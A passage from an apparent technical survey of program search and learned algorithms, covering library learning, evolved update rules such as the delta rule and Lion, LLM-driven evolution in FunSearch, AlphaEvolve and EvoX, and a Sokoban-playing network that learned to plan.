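DreamCoder came closest in a separate experiment on lists, for which the researchers supplied both *map* and *fold*. It first learned *filter*, then used it to define a function that finds the largest number in a list, and used that function to define one that finds the *n*th largest. It then sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written with only the starting primitives, the program makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

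The function that finds the largest number does compare candidates and return the best one. But it gets its candidates from the input, like BFGP's program for finding the smallest item, and DreamCoder used it only to rank and sort numbers.

Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder on a domain they describe as planning, in which a program moves a simulated hand to copy a tower of blocks. DreamCoder's library came to include functions for building walls, bridges and pyramids of different sizes, which they call "planning macros". DreamCoder solved nearly all of the test towers with both the library and the neural guide, but never more than 60% without one or the other. However, each program copies one given tower, and the macros are building instructions with adjustable dimensions. DreamCoder compared alternative programs to find one that worked, and the finished program only carried out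 its instructions.

### Library learning since DreamCoder

Later systems have applied the same idea to mathematical proofs, where the reusable parts are lemmas, smaller results that help to prove larger ones. LEGO-Prover, for example, stores lemmas it has proved and retrieves them for new proofs. However, a study described in *VeriBase* (2026), a paper on theorem libraries for software verification, found that LEGO-Prover reused few of its lemmas and did not measurably improve on systems with the same computing budget. *VeriBase* also discusses DreamProver, which uses DreamCoder's wake-sleep cycle to refine its lemmas and make them easier to transfer.

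*Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) identifies a different limitation of DreamCoder, which compresses the particular solutions it has found even though other solutions to the same tasks might have led to a better library. The paper instead studies whether there is any library that gives every task in a set at least one solution, and proves that an algorithm can decide this for certain kinds of languages.

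DreamCoder can extract functions only from tasks it has solved. To add a search procedure to its library, it would first have to solve some task with a program that searches, and that program would have to be short enough to find using the existing functions. Tasks that a shorter program can solve without searching, such as most of those in the Lisp experiment, would never provide such a program.

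## Learning rules found by search: from the delta rule to AutoML-Zero

A program that stores its answers fails when the answers change from task to task. If a program search scores each program on many tasks, and a program can find out the right answers only from examples, then a good program must be able to learn. Several researchers have set up searches like this, and the searches have found learned update rules, or methods for training other models.

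### Evolving the delta rule

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, evolved update rules for very small networks, with two to seven inputs connected directly to one output. After each training example, the rule changed every weight using four numbers: the input on that connection (*a*), the network's output (*o*), the correct output (*t*) and the current weight (*w*). Chalmers fixed the form of the rule in advance:

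Δ*w* = *k*₀(*k*₁*w* + *k*₂*a* + *k*₃*o* + *k*₄*t* + *k*₅*wa* + *k*₆*wo* + *k*₇*wt* + *k*₈*ao* + *k*₉*at* + *k*₁₀*ot*)

Only the coefficients evolved. The 35-bit genome used five bits for the scale *k*₀, which ranged from −64 to 64, and three bits for each of the other ten coefficients, which could be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4.

People already knew a good rule for such networks, the delta rule, which amounts to gradient descent for a single-layer network. One version is Δ*w* = 8*a*(*t* − *o*). If the output *o* is 0.3 and the target *t* is 1, the rule adds 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 to the weight of every input *a* that is 1 and leaves the weights of inputs that are 0 unchanged.

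The system scored each rule by using it to train networks with random starting weights, usually on 20 tasks. Each network went through its examples ten times, and the rule's score was 100% minus the average error afterwards. A rule that produced no learning scored about 50%, and a well-scaled delta rule scored about 98%. The population held 40 rules and evolved for 1,000 generations.

The best rules from ten runs scored between 79.2% and 98.3%, with an average of 92.3%. Two of the ten were versions of the delta rule, and Chalmers estimates that it appeared in perhaps 20% of all such runs. Two more were very similar to it. The highest-scoring rule was Δ*w* = 8(*a* − 0.5)(*t* − *o*), which also adjusts the weights of inputs that are 0, but moves them in the opposite direction.

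The encoding made this discovery fairly easy. About 23,000 of the 34 billion possible genomes, or one in 1.5 million, encode some version of the delta rule. A run tests at most 40,000 genomes, and that many random guesses would include a delta rule less than 3% of the time, so selection did help. Chalmers acknowledges that he knew a simple formula of this form would work. He adds that evolving backpropagation, which extends gradient descent to networks with several layers, would take either a much more complex encoding or one rigged to allow it.

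### One task or twenty

Chalmers then varied the number of tasks used in evolution and tested the winning rules on ten new ones.

| Tasks during evolution | Score on those tasks | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 53% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 91.9% |

With a single task, evolution found learning rules that did well on that task but barely beat chance on others. Scores on new tasks rose with the number of tasks used in evolution, and from about ten tasks onwards they nearly matched the scores on the tasks used in evolution.

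A rule for changing weights can suit only one task. One of the tasks was to recognize a single pattern, so the correct output was 0 for eleven of its twelve examples. A rule that keeps lowering every weight, regardless of the correct output, would soon make the network always answer 0. It would score about 92% on this task without learning anything from the examples, but about 50% on a task where half the answers are 1.

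This is direct evidence that varied tasks favor general update rules over specialized ones. But every candidate was an update rule, so the experiment doesn't show that varied tasks would produce a learning method if the candidates could have been other kinds of program.

### Programs that could learn or memorize

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) left more to evolution, which wrote the instructions in all three parts of each program. `Setup` prepares the memory, `Predict` produces an answer from an example's inputs, and `Learn` runs after the correct answer becomes available. The 65 available operations were ones people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines and multiplying a matrix by a vector. They included no derivatives, so evolution also had to find the instructions for calculating any gradients a program used.

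A fixed skeleton ran the three parts:

```
run Setup
for each training example:
    run Predict on the inputs
    put the correct answer in memory
    run Learn
for each test example:
    run Predict on the inputs
    compare the prediction with the correct answer
```

Real and colleagues wrote both loops. They supplied the method of learning by going through examples one by one and changing something after each, and evolution had to find what to change.

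AutoML-Zero began with linear regression, where the correct answer is a weighted sum of eight inputs. It allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the length of each part of a program to match a known solution. Even so, only about one random program in 10 million beat a handwritten linear model trained by gradient descent. Evolution found such programs about five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

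For the next step, small two-layer neural networks with random weights generated the correct answers. Random search now found no solutions. Evolution did, but what it found depended on the number of tasks. With one task, it reproduced the network's formula and wrote the weights into the code. With up to 100 tasks, each with different weights, it also evolved code to learn them. In plainer notation, the result is:

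```
Predict:
    hidden = first-layer weights × inputs
    set negative values in hidden to 0
    prediction = hidden · second-layer weights

Learn:
    step = learning rate × (correct answer − prediction)
    for each hidden unit that was above 0:
        add step × its second-layer weight × inputs
            to its first-layer weights
        add step to its second-layer weight
```

The original uses vector operations instead of the inner loop. The first-layer update matches backpropagation, because it passes the error back through the second-layer weights. The second-layer update is only approximate, because the evolved code uses the same step for all active units, whereas exact gradient descent would multiply the step by each unit's activity.

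This result relied heavily on the known solution, which still determined the available operations and the program lengths. In their main experiments, Real and colleagues removed those restrictions, started from empty programs and used tasks with real images, such as telling two kinds of object apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that evolution had not used.

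AutoML-Zero tuned the best program and tested it on full-size images, with 3,072 inputs instead of the 256 or fewer used in evolution. The program classified 84.1% of them correctly, against 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear model. It was also ahead on three other image collections. Unlike the two-layer network, it made two noisy copies of the input and multiplied them together through a matrix of weights, then updated the matrix using a correctly calculated gradient, scaled to a fixed length.

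The same program exploited the order in which the skeleton calls `Predict` and `Learn`. At the end of `Predict` it replaced its current weights with the sum of all its earlier ones, and at the start of `Learn` it put the current ones back. This had no effect during training, when the two parts alternate, but `Learn` never runs during testing, so the summed weights stayed in place. Summing or averaging weights over the course of training is a known way to get steadier predictions, and evolution had found it too.

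Each processor core processed 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, including duplicates that the system detected early and weak programs that it abandoned. At the lower rate, the 10,000 processes in the main experiments would process almost 9 trillion programs in the usual five days.

### Techniques that depended on the task

Real and colleagues also started evolution from the two-layer network and changed the training conditions. They repeated each experiment 30 times, along with a control.

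| Condition | Technique that evolved | Runs | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise added inside the network | 8 | 0 |
| 10 passes through the examples instead of 100 | Learning rate that shrinks during training | 30 | 3 |
| Ten classes | Learning rate calculated from the average weight | 24 | 0 |

The first two make sense. Noise stops a network from memorizing a small set of examples, and a shrinking learning rate allows large steps early and smaller ones later, which helps when training is short. Real and colleagues don't know why the third helps. The controls matter because a technique that appeared once could be an accident.

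The skeleton also limited what evolution could find. It handled one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that compare examples within a batch. The evolved parts had no loops or function calls, so a deeper network would have needed separate code for every layer.

### Search that starts from a working optimizer

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wanted an update rule that engineers could use on large models, so they supplied the training loop, the model and the gradient. Evolutionary search generated only the function that turns the gradient into a change in the weights. The search started from AdamW, the standard optimizer, and could use 45 mathematical operations and two variables for tracking past gradients. The researchers left out loops, conditionals and new functions because these didn't improve the results in early trials.

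Good programs were still rare. A random search over 2 million programs found nothing close to AdamW. Each evolutionary search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but ran only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because the rest duplicated earlier ones. By the end, about 70% of the statements in a typical program had no effect. Chen and colleagues allowed such statements because a mutation changes only one statement, while an improvement may require changing several. A statement with no effect can become useful after a later mutation, which makes these improvements easier to reach.

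Their chosen program, Lion, does this for each weight:

```
direction = sign of (0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient)
momentum = 0.99 × momentum + 0.01 × gradient
move the weight one step against direction
```

The rule also includes a standard term that shrinks large weights. If the momentum is 0.5 and the gradient is −1, the sum is 0.35 and the weight goes down by one step. If the gradient is −5 instead, the sum is −0.05 and the weight goes up by a step of the same size, whereas AdamW would vary the step size.

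The raw program was messier. It produced the sign by dividing a number by the square root of its square, and it included an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. Chen and colleagues removed these by hand after checking that they contributed nothing, so the published version is partly a human edit. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that used training runs of only 500 steps and also arrived at sign-based updates.

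Oh et al. (2025) searched for an update rule by gradient descent instead of evolution. Their rule, DiscoRL, is for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The rule is a neural network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent's weights are then adjusted to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Many agents learn this way in different games. The system works backwards through their updates to calculate how each weight in the rule affected their later rewards, then adjusts the rule's weights to increase those rewards.

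Some of the agents' predictions have no preset meaning, so the rule can determine what agents learn to predict. Oh and colleagues found that the agents learned to anticipate events such as large rewards. Unlike Lion, however, the rule cannot be read as a formula.

### What transferred

Lion worked on models far larger than those used to find it. The evolutionary search scored programs on training runs that took up to 20 minutes on one chip, and some of the final tasks were more than 10,000 times larger. Finding a program that worked at that scale required extra selection, because scores on the small tasks often kept improving after results on larger ones had begun to fall. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, then 100 times larger, and kept those that still beat the baseline.

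With Lion, one image classifier reached 77.4% accuracy instead of 75.5%, and some models needed as little as a fifth of the computation to match AdamW's results. The benefit was smaller with small batches. On the largest text collection, models trained with Lion predicted text no better during training than those trained with the standard optimizer, but they did somewhat better on tests.

Oh and colleagues first trained a rule on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments. They then trained a second rule on the Atari games and those two collections, 103 environments in total, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules performed well in environments with very different observations and actions, and they improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied. This agrees with Chalmers's result, though the experiment was much larger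 and used a different search method.

Two papers from November 2026 tested the 103-environment rule under other conditions. One of them, *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), compared it with DQN, a well-known handwritten algorithm, using small networks and short training. The discovered rule scored higher than DQN on two of six games and lower on four, including Breakout, where it scored 1.6 against DQN's 9.2. Oh and colleagues had designed the rule with larger, image-based agents and much longer training, so this result mainly shows that its advantage depends on the setting.

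Gaspard also repeated the discovery process on sixteen artificial games generated by random neural networks. The new rule outperformed its untrained version on all 26 test games but did worse than DQN on the six that people had designed. It was trained on only 225 million steps of experience, compared with about 34 billion for the Atari rule, so it isn't clear whether more training or more varied games would let it match DQN.

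Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used the 103-environment rule to train agents alongside partners that were also learning, a situation not included in the search that produced the rule. In short navigation runs the team's score rose, but when they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, it did slightly worse than before training, so the partner's learning had made up for the agent's decline. With eight times as much training, the discovered rule overtook a standard handwritten method, both with the agent's own partner and with unfamiliar ones.

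Other 2026 projects have language models propose the changes. In *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the models edited five components of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and scores improved on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The gain depended on the starting point. The median was 40% for one algorithm when the search started from the team's own basic version of it, but 2.6% on the nine tasks where it started from a strong public version. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches over complete update rules but keeps the agent's network and the optimizer fixed. In *CliffSearch* (2026), one version of the search for a new optimizer still ranked the original optimizer, Adam, first.

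### Whether learning was the assigned task

None of these searches gave a rule credit for resembling gradient descent. They scored only how well the resulting models or agents performed. But in most of them, the researchers had already decided that the answer would be an update rule:

| Search | What the researchers supplied | What search had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Network, training loop, form of the rule | Eleven numbers |
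| Real and colleagues | Training loop, call to `Learn`, basic mathematics | The model and its update rule |
| Chen and colleagues | Model, training loop, gradient, AdamW | A formula for using the gradient |
| Oh and colleagues | Agents, training loop, gradient descent toward targets | A network that sets the targets |

The first, third and fourth are cases of meta-optimization, because every candidate was a way of training something. AutoML-Zero is less clear-cut. Its skeleton included a `Learn` function, but a program could leave it empty and still get a perfect score if it had the right weights in its code. Evolution solved the single task this way, and produced a learning procedure only when there were too many tasks for one set of weights to work on all of them.

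Whether these rules search when they run depends on the definition of search. An update rule moves the weights through many settings, which people ordinarily call optimization. But the evolved `Learn` function calculates one step and takes it, without comparing settings to see which is better. By Vendrov's measure, this is hardly search.

The rules handle problems of different sizes. They work with any number of examples because the supplied loop keeps calling them, and Lion works on models of any size because its operations apply to whole arrays of weights.

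These rules also accept a wider range of goals than any program in the earlier experiments. Lion can train a model on any objective with a computable gradient, and DiscoRL can train an agent on any reward. This comes close to what Wentworth means by retargeting, although the rules return a trained model instead of a plan. The flexibility comes largely from the setup, which supplies the goal to the rule through the gradient or reward.

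A harder test would remove the separate `Learn` step and give a program its examples only as part of its input, as when a language model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt. Any learning procedure the search found would then have to be inside what AutoML-Zero calls `Predict`.

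## Search programs evolved with language models

Genetic programming changes programs at random, using primitives that people have chosen. A newer kind of evolutionary program search replaces random mutation and crossover with a language model, which takes one or more earlier programs and writes a new version. An evaluator, usually written by the researchers, runs the new version and scores it. The system stores the program with its score and favors high-scoring programs when it picks the next ones to show the model.

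A language model can write loops, recursive calls and swaps in ordinary Python, so nobody has to supply them as primitives. But it was also trained on much existing code, including textbook search algorithms, which makes it harder to tell what evolution has discovered.

### A priority function for cap sets

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, an early system of this kind. One of the paper's problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three vectors form a line. Three vectors form a line if, in every position, their entries are all the same or all different, as in (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). In 2023, mathematicians knew the size of the largest cap set only for vectors with up to six entries.

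The researchers wrote a greedy skeleton, which always takes the option that looks best at the moment:

```
give every vector a score, using the priority function
start with an empty set
while some vector can join without completing a line:
    add the one with the highest score
```

The language model rewrote only the priority function, which takes one vector and returns a number. Each prompt contained two earlier versions, the worse one first, and the model wrote a third. The system kept several separate populations of programs and favored shorter programs as well as better ones. The model generated about a million programs in total.

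The first priority function gave every vector the same score. If the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order, it collects exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s. Any vector containing a 2 completes a line with two vectors already in the set, one made by changing all its 2s to 0s and the other by changing them all to 1s. For vectors with two entries, this gives a set of 4, the largest possible. For vectors with eight entries, it gives 256. With the best evolved function, the same skeleton collected 512 vectors with eight entries, more than anyone had found before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

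The evolved function is a heuristic that scores each vector on its own, partly by whether the same entry appears in matching positions counted from the start and from the end. The skeleton compares the vectors and never reverses a choice. Cazenave's Go formulas were likewise heuristics used within a tree search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that keeping the skeleton fixed generally improved results, because the model didn't have to keep rewriting familiar code and risk breaking it.

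FunSearch evolved heuristics for bin packing in the same way. In this problem, a program must place each item as it arrives and use as few bins as possible. The usual rule, best fit, picks the bin with the least room that can still hold the item. If an item of size 30 arrives and two bins have 38 and 70 units free, best fit picks the first and leaves a gap of 8, which may never be filled. The evolved heuristics typically use a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, so they would tend to pick the second. On one set of problems with 100,000 items, an evolved heuristic used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% more for best fit.

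### Programs that search for mathematical objects

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, can edit a whole file of several hundred lines. Users mark the parts that may change, and the rest stays fixed (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Users also choose what kind of program to evolve. The program can construct a solution directly, as in FunSearch, or it can be a search algorithm that looks for a solution within a fixed budget. AlphaEvolve developed one search algorithm that found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, Strassen's method of 1969, takes 49.

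Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. When they wanted a good construction and did not need to understand how the program found it, they used what they call search mode. A very simple program for this mode might be:

```
start from the best construction found so far
until 100 seconds have passed:
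    make a small random change
    keep the change if it improves the construction
return the result
```

The evaluator runs the program for its allotted time and scores the best construction it returns. Calling a language model is slow, but a single call can produce a program that quickly tries millions of constructions. Because each new program starts from the best construction so far, selection may favor programs that explore widely early on and ones that make small, specialized repairs later. The final construction often comes from several such programs run one after another.

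These programs search when they run, but it was the researchers who decided that they should. On the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to suggest a mathematical function directly. Each call to the language model produced only one candidate, so they also had the evaluator test thousands of simple variations on it. This handwritten search worked poorly, which led them to the idea of evolving the search instead. They later found that asking for search programs gave much better results than asking for constructions.

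### What search mode found, and with how much advice

One problem is to place as many points as possible on a 64 by 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. (Three evenly spaced points on a line also count as one.) The record was 110. Other mathematicians had guessed that 112 was possible, because the best known number usually doubled when the grid's side doubled, and it was 56 for a 32 by 32 grid. They had spent months looking for a set of 112 points. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that a good set would probably be nearly symmetric, with most of its points near the edges, and it found a set of 112 in a few days.

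Search mode improved other records too, and the amount of advice varied:

| Problem | Earlier record | Search mode | Advice in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a 64 by 64 grid, no isosceles triangles | 110 | 112 | Likely symmetry and position of the points |
| Points in a 10 by 10 by 10 grid, no five on a sphere or plane | 27 | 28 | None reported |
| Upper bound in an autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | A known method for choosing which way to adjust a function |

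Georgiev and colleagues credit the second result to AlphaEvolve trying thousands of unusual local search methods until one happened to work. The third problem is to find a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its mirror image. Damek Davis later tried various other optimization methods on it and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's result.

AlphaEvolve sometimes needed human advice to succeed. On a problem about sets of whole numbers and their differences, it could not beat the record until the researchers gave it code for a known family of such sets. It generally did much better when an expert in the subject wrote the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints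 and scores would steer it toward valid solutions.

The evolved search programs are usually specialized. There is no reason to expect a program that improves a 110-point set on one grid to work well from an empty grid, let alone to pack circles. To use search mode on a new problem, the researchers write a new evaluator and evolve new programs. They found, however, that evolving programs on several related problems at once, such as different numbers of points in different dimensions, produced more widely useful search methods.

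### Generalizer mode

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every size of a problem, and the evaluator averages the program's scores over many sizes. One test was a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an *n* by *n* grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple method uses 2*n* − 2 tiles. When *n* is a perfect square, the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, so a 2025 by 2025 grid needs 2,112 tiles, compared with 4,048 for the simple method.

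AlphaEvolve can solve small grids by brute force. Its prompts included tilings of small grids from earlier programs, often with encouragement to extend the pattern. It eventually produced programs that were optimal for every grid size that is a perfect square. Their results on other sizes were inconsistent, which is unsurprising because the evaluator tested only perfect squares.

AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode can produce general procedures, but they may be general because they don't search. A program that contains the pattern for a tiling can construct one of any size without comparing it with other tilings. In another generalizer experiment, on overlapping triangles, the prompt asked for readable algorithms that avoid black-box optimization. AlphaEvolve's attempts did worse than a known construction on large instances until the researchers suggested that construction as a starting point.

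### Evolving the outer strategy

In AlphaEvolve, people write the rules for choosing which earlier programs the language model sees. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets these rules evolve too. A strategy in EvoX sets which program the model changes, which other programs it sees as inspiration, and whether it should make a small refinement, a structural change or any kind of change. EvoX checks progress after each tenth of the run. If the best score has hardly improved, a language model writes a new strategy, using a record of how earlier strategies did and a summary of the current programs.

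Liu and colleagues follow one run of 100 steps, in which the programs had to remove noise from a changing signal:

| From step | Strategy | Main gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choose programs at random | Small |
| 20 | Keep refining the best program | None |
| 40 | Combine programs that are good at different things | 0.119 |
| 60 | Make large changes, favoring neglected programs | 0.056 |
| 90 | Make small changes, still favoring neglected programs | 0.022 |

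The final score was 34.1% higher than with random choice throughout. At step 20, EvoX was refining a simple moving average, which could not handle complex noise however much EvoX refined it.

Liu and colleagues also compared EvoX with four standard fixed strategies on a problem about spreading points out inside a triangle. They started EvoX from each strategy in turn, and each time it kept improving after the fixed version had leveled off. Among the four openly available systems tested, EvoX had the best or tied for the best result on seven of eight mathematical tasks, with three runs per system and GPT-5 writing the programs. On 172 programming problems, its median score was 75.5, against 56.2 for the best of the others.

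The strategy for choosing programs matters less when the language model is strong enough. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, even choosing programs at random gave large improvements on a task about sending data between cloud services.

EvoX is a case of meta-optimization, because it evolves strategies to make a search work better. The evolved strategies are also familiar. The rule that favors neglected programs is UCB, which UCT adapts to tree search. Handwritten code still calls the model, runs the programs and keeps the scores, while the strategy determines where to search next. EvoX evolves new strategies in every run instead of finding one to use everywhere.

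Other systems in this family are also openly available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the results don't depend on one company's private system.

### Planning heuristics written by language models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, generated programs with a language model but did not evolve them. For each of eight planning domains, they asked the model 25 times for a Python function that estimates how many actions remain before the goal. They tested all 25 functions on training problems and kept the best, without showing the model the results.

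A handwritten planner used the chosen function to decide which situations to explore first. The planner allowed only legal actions and stopped only at the goal, so a bad function could slow the search but couldn't produce a wrong plan.

The function for stacking blocks adds 1 for each block that is out of place, plus 2 for every block on top of it. A misplaced block with three others above it adds 7. The total can overestimate the number of moves, but it helps guide the planner. The largest training problem had 29 blocks and the largest test problem had 488.

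The planner solved 373 of 720 test problems with heuristic functions written by the model DeepSeek R1. It solved 243 with a standard general-purpose heuristic and 120 with breadth-first search, which uses no heuristic. The best existing method for learning heuristic functions solved 371, but it ran in a much faster planner. R1's advantage over the standard heuristic came mainly from a few domains. On Sokoban, R1's function solved 30 of 90 problems and the standard heuristic solved 31.

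One of the heuristic functions contains a search algorithm, although Corrêa and colleagues had asked only for an estimate. The function is for a domain in which an agent walks along a corridor, collects spanners and tightens nuts at the end. Before planning begins, it runs a breadth-first search over the map to find the distance between every pair of locations.

### How the evolved programs compare

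The programs differ a great deal in how much they search and how widely they apply:

| Program | What people supplied | Compares candidates when it runs | Handles any size | Accepts other goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set priority function | Greedy skeleton | No, the skeleton does | Only through the skeleton's loop | No |
| Search-mode program | Evaluator, time limit, request for a search, often advice | Yes, often millions | Usually made for one size | No |
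| Generalizer program | Evaluator covering many sizes | Not necessarily | Yes, at least for the kinds of size tested | No |
| EvoX strategy | Outer loop, three kinds of change | Only to choose which programs to work on | Yes, any number of stored programs | Possibly, but EvoX evolves it for one task |
| Planning heuristic | Planner, two example heuristics | Usually not | Yes | Any goal in its domain |

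The search-mode programs are the clearest examples so far of evolved code that searches. None of the programs is a general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense. The planning heuristics accept the widest range of goals within a domain, because they read the goal from the problem description, but a handwritten planner does the searching.

The column for what people supplied leaves out the language model, which is probably the largest contribution of all.

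### Recall or discovery

Language models are trained on text that describes tree search, hill-climbing and simulated annealing, a kind of hill-climbing that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. If an evolved program uses one of these methods, the model may have reproduced it from that text or combined it with other material from its training. Brave's genetic programming system had no such training and had to build a tree search from a few operations.

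Python libraries also make it harder to tell what evolution discovered, because evolved programs can call existing algorithms. For circle packing, EvoX evolved a program that starts from a hexagonal pattern and improves it with SLSQP. Evolution selected both the pattern and SLSQP, but SLSQP is a standard optimization method that people had invented long before.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues reply that a result better than any known one can't have come from the model's training data. That is a good argument that the 512-vector cap set is new, but a weaker one that the search algorithm is new, because a standard algorithm can find a new object. The 112-point set, for example, is new even if the program that found it is standard. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas for a problem.

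In some of Georgiev and colleagues' results, the language model could have recalled the construction itself from its training data. On one problem in four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one almost exactly. This impressed Georgiev and colleagues, partly because they had not given it the paper, but the language model could have seen the paper in training. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve did poorly until they gave it the size of a known construction. It then improved immediately and eventually reached that size. The hint could have led the model to recall something from its training data, or just to drop weaker approaches.

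The best reply to the worry about recall is that a search method the language model suggests, such as simulated annealing, survives only if it scores well. One of the autocorrelation problems offers some support. AlphaEvolve's early programs reached a bound of 0.8962, where higher is better. Its programs started using gradients only after several more hours, and the bound eventually rose to 0.961. Gradient methods were presumably in the language model's training data from the start, but that alone was not enough to produce the higher bound.

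In search mode, however, the prompt asked for a search program, so selection mostly chose among different ways of searching. The results do not show that search would beat other kinds of program if the prompt had not asked for it. Selection also seems to have contributed little to the breadth-first search in the spanner heuristic. The model wrote that search without seeing any scores, and a simpler calculation would have been enough because every map in that domain was a one-way corridor.

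In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied how programs improve in such systems. They recorded 121 runs of four systems, including EvoX, on 16 tasks. For each of 36 points where a run had reached a new best score, they gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. The exact program was therefore partly luck, but much of the improvement could be reproduced from the prompt. This doesn't separate recall from selection, because the prompts contained earlier programs that selection had already favored.

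In their other test, they stopped the language model partway through a run and used a standard tuning method to adjust only the numbers in a program, such as step sizes. On mathematical tasks, 24 tuning trials matched or beat the run's final score for 13 of the 15 programs they compared. Late progress in these runs often needed no new algorithm. Changes to a program's overall structure were less common than changes to its numbers, but more likely to improve the score.

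Several experiments could separate recall from selection more directly:

| Experiment | Expected result if the search comes mainly from training | Expected result if selection is doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the same number of programs without showing earlier ones | Equally good search programs appear | The programs are clearly worse |
| Keep the loop but ignore scores when choosing what to show the model | Search programs spread anyway | They don't spread |
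| Leave search out of the prompt and vary the time limit | Search programs are common at any limit | They take over only when they have time to pay off |
| Use a model trained on code without search algorithms | Search programs hardly ever appear | They appear, but more slowly |

Corrêa and colleagues' method resembles the first experiment and shows that independent attempts can be very good, but they did not compare it with an evolutionary version. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite a study in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems, which is a reason to take that experiment seriously.

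Another option is to give the model an unfamiliar problem. Georgiev and colleagues did this informally after finding that the language model seemed to have memorized the answers to several logic puzzles from a book. They invented a puzzle with three guards and money behind three doors, and AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes. The model is unlikely to have memorized the answer to a new puzzle, but it could still have learned the general trick for questioning guards who may lie, just as a model given an unfamiliar optimization problem has still learned simulated annealing.

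Only the last experiment in the table removes that kind of knowledge. It would be expensive with a large model. It would be difficult with any model because search appears in so much ordinary code, such as route finders and game players, often under other names.

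## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan

The language models in AlphaEvolve and EvoX had seen search algorithms in their training data, but a network that starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle has no such examples to learn from. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks of this kind on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that the papers on BFGP left out. They argued that the best network had learned to plan, based on its behavior. Other researchers have since found plans inside networks of the same design.

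### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. Boxes can also block each other. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a level in which the network moved one box a square to the right, then tried to push a second box to its target and cut a third box off from its target, which made the level unsolvable.

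Guez and colleagues trained the network on 900,000 levels, each a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The training was model-free, meaning the network had no simulator of the game and no planning algorithm. Gradient descent made actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected.

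The network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid that holds one number for each square of the board. Each layer updates every square by the same rule, which uses that square, its eight neighbors and a summary of the whole board. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. The numbers in the channels carry over to the next move.

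### Evidence from behavior

Guez and colleagues compared this network with six others on levels that none of them had seen in training:

| Network | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated layers with a grid-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| Deep residual network, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which simulates possible futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
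| Repeated layers with a memory that isn't a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, a close relative of TreeQN with built-in tree search | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network, with a built-in planning calculation | 12% | 56% |

After a billion steps, the three networks with built-in planning solved fewer levels than three of the four general ones. I2A, one of the three planning networks, had reached 90% in its original paper, but under different training conditions. The repeated-layer network's success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points when levels had seven boxes instead of four. The success rate of a smaller version, with one layer that ran once per move, fell by 18.5 points.

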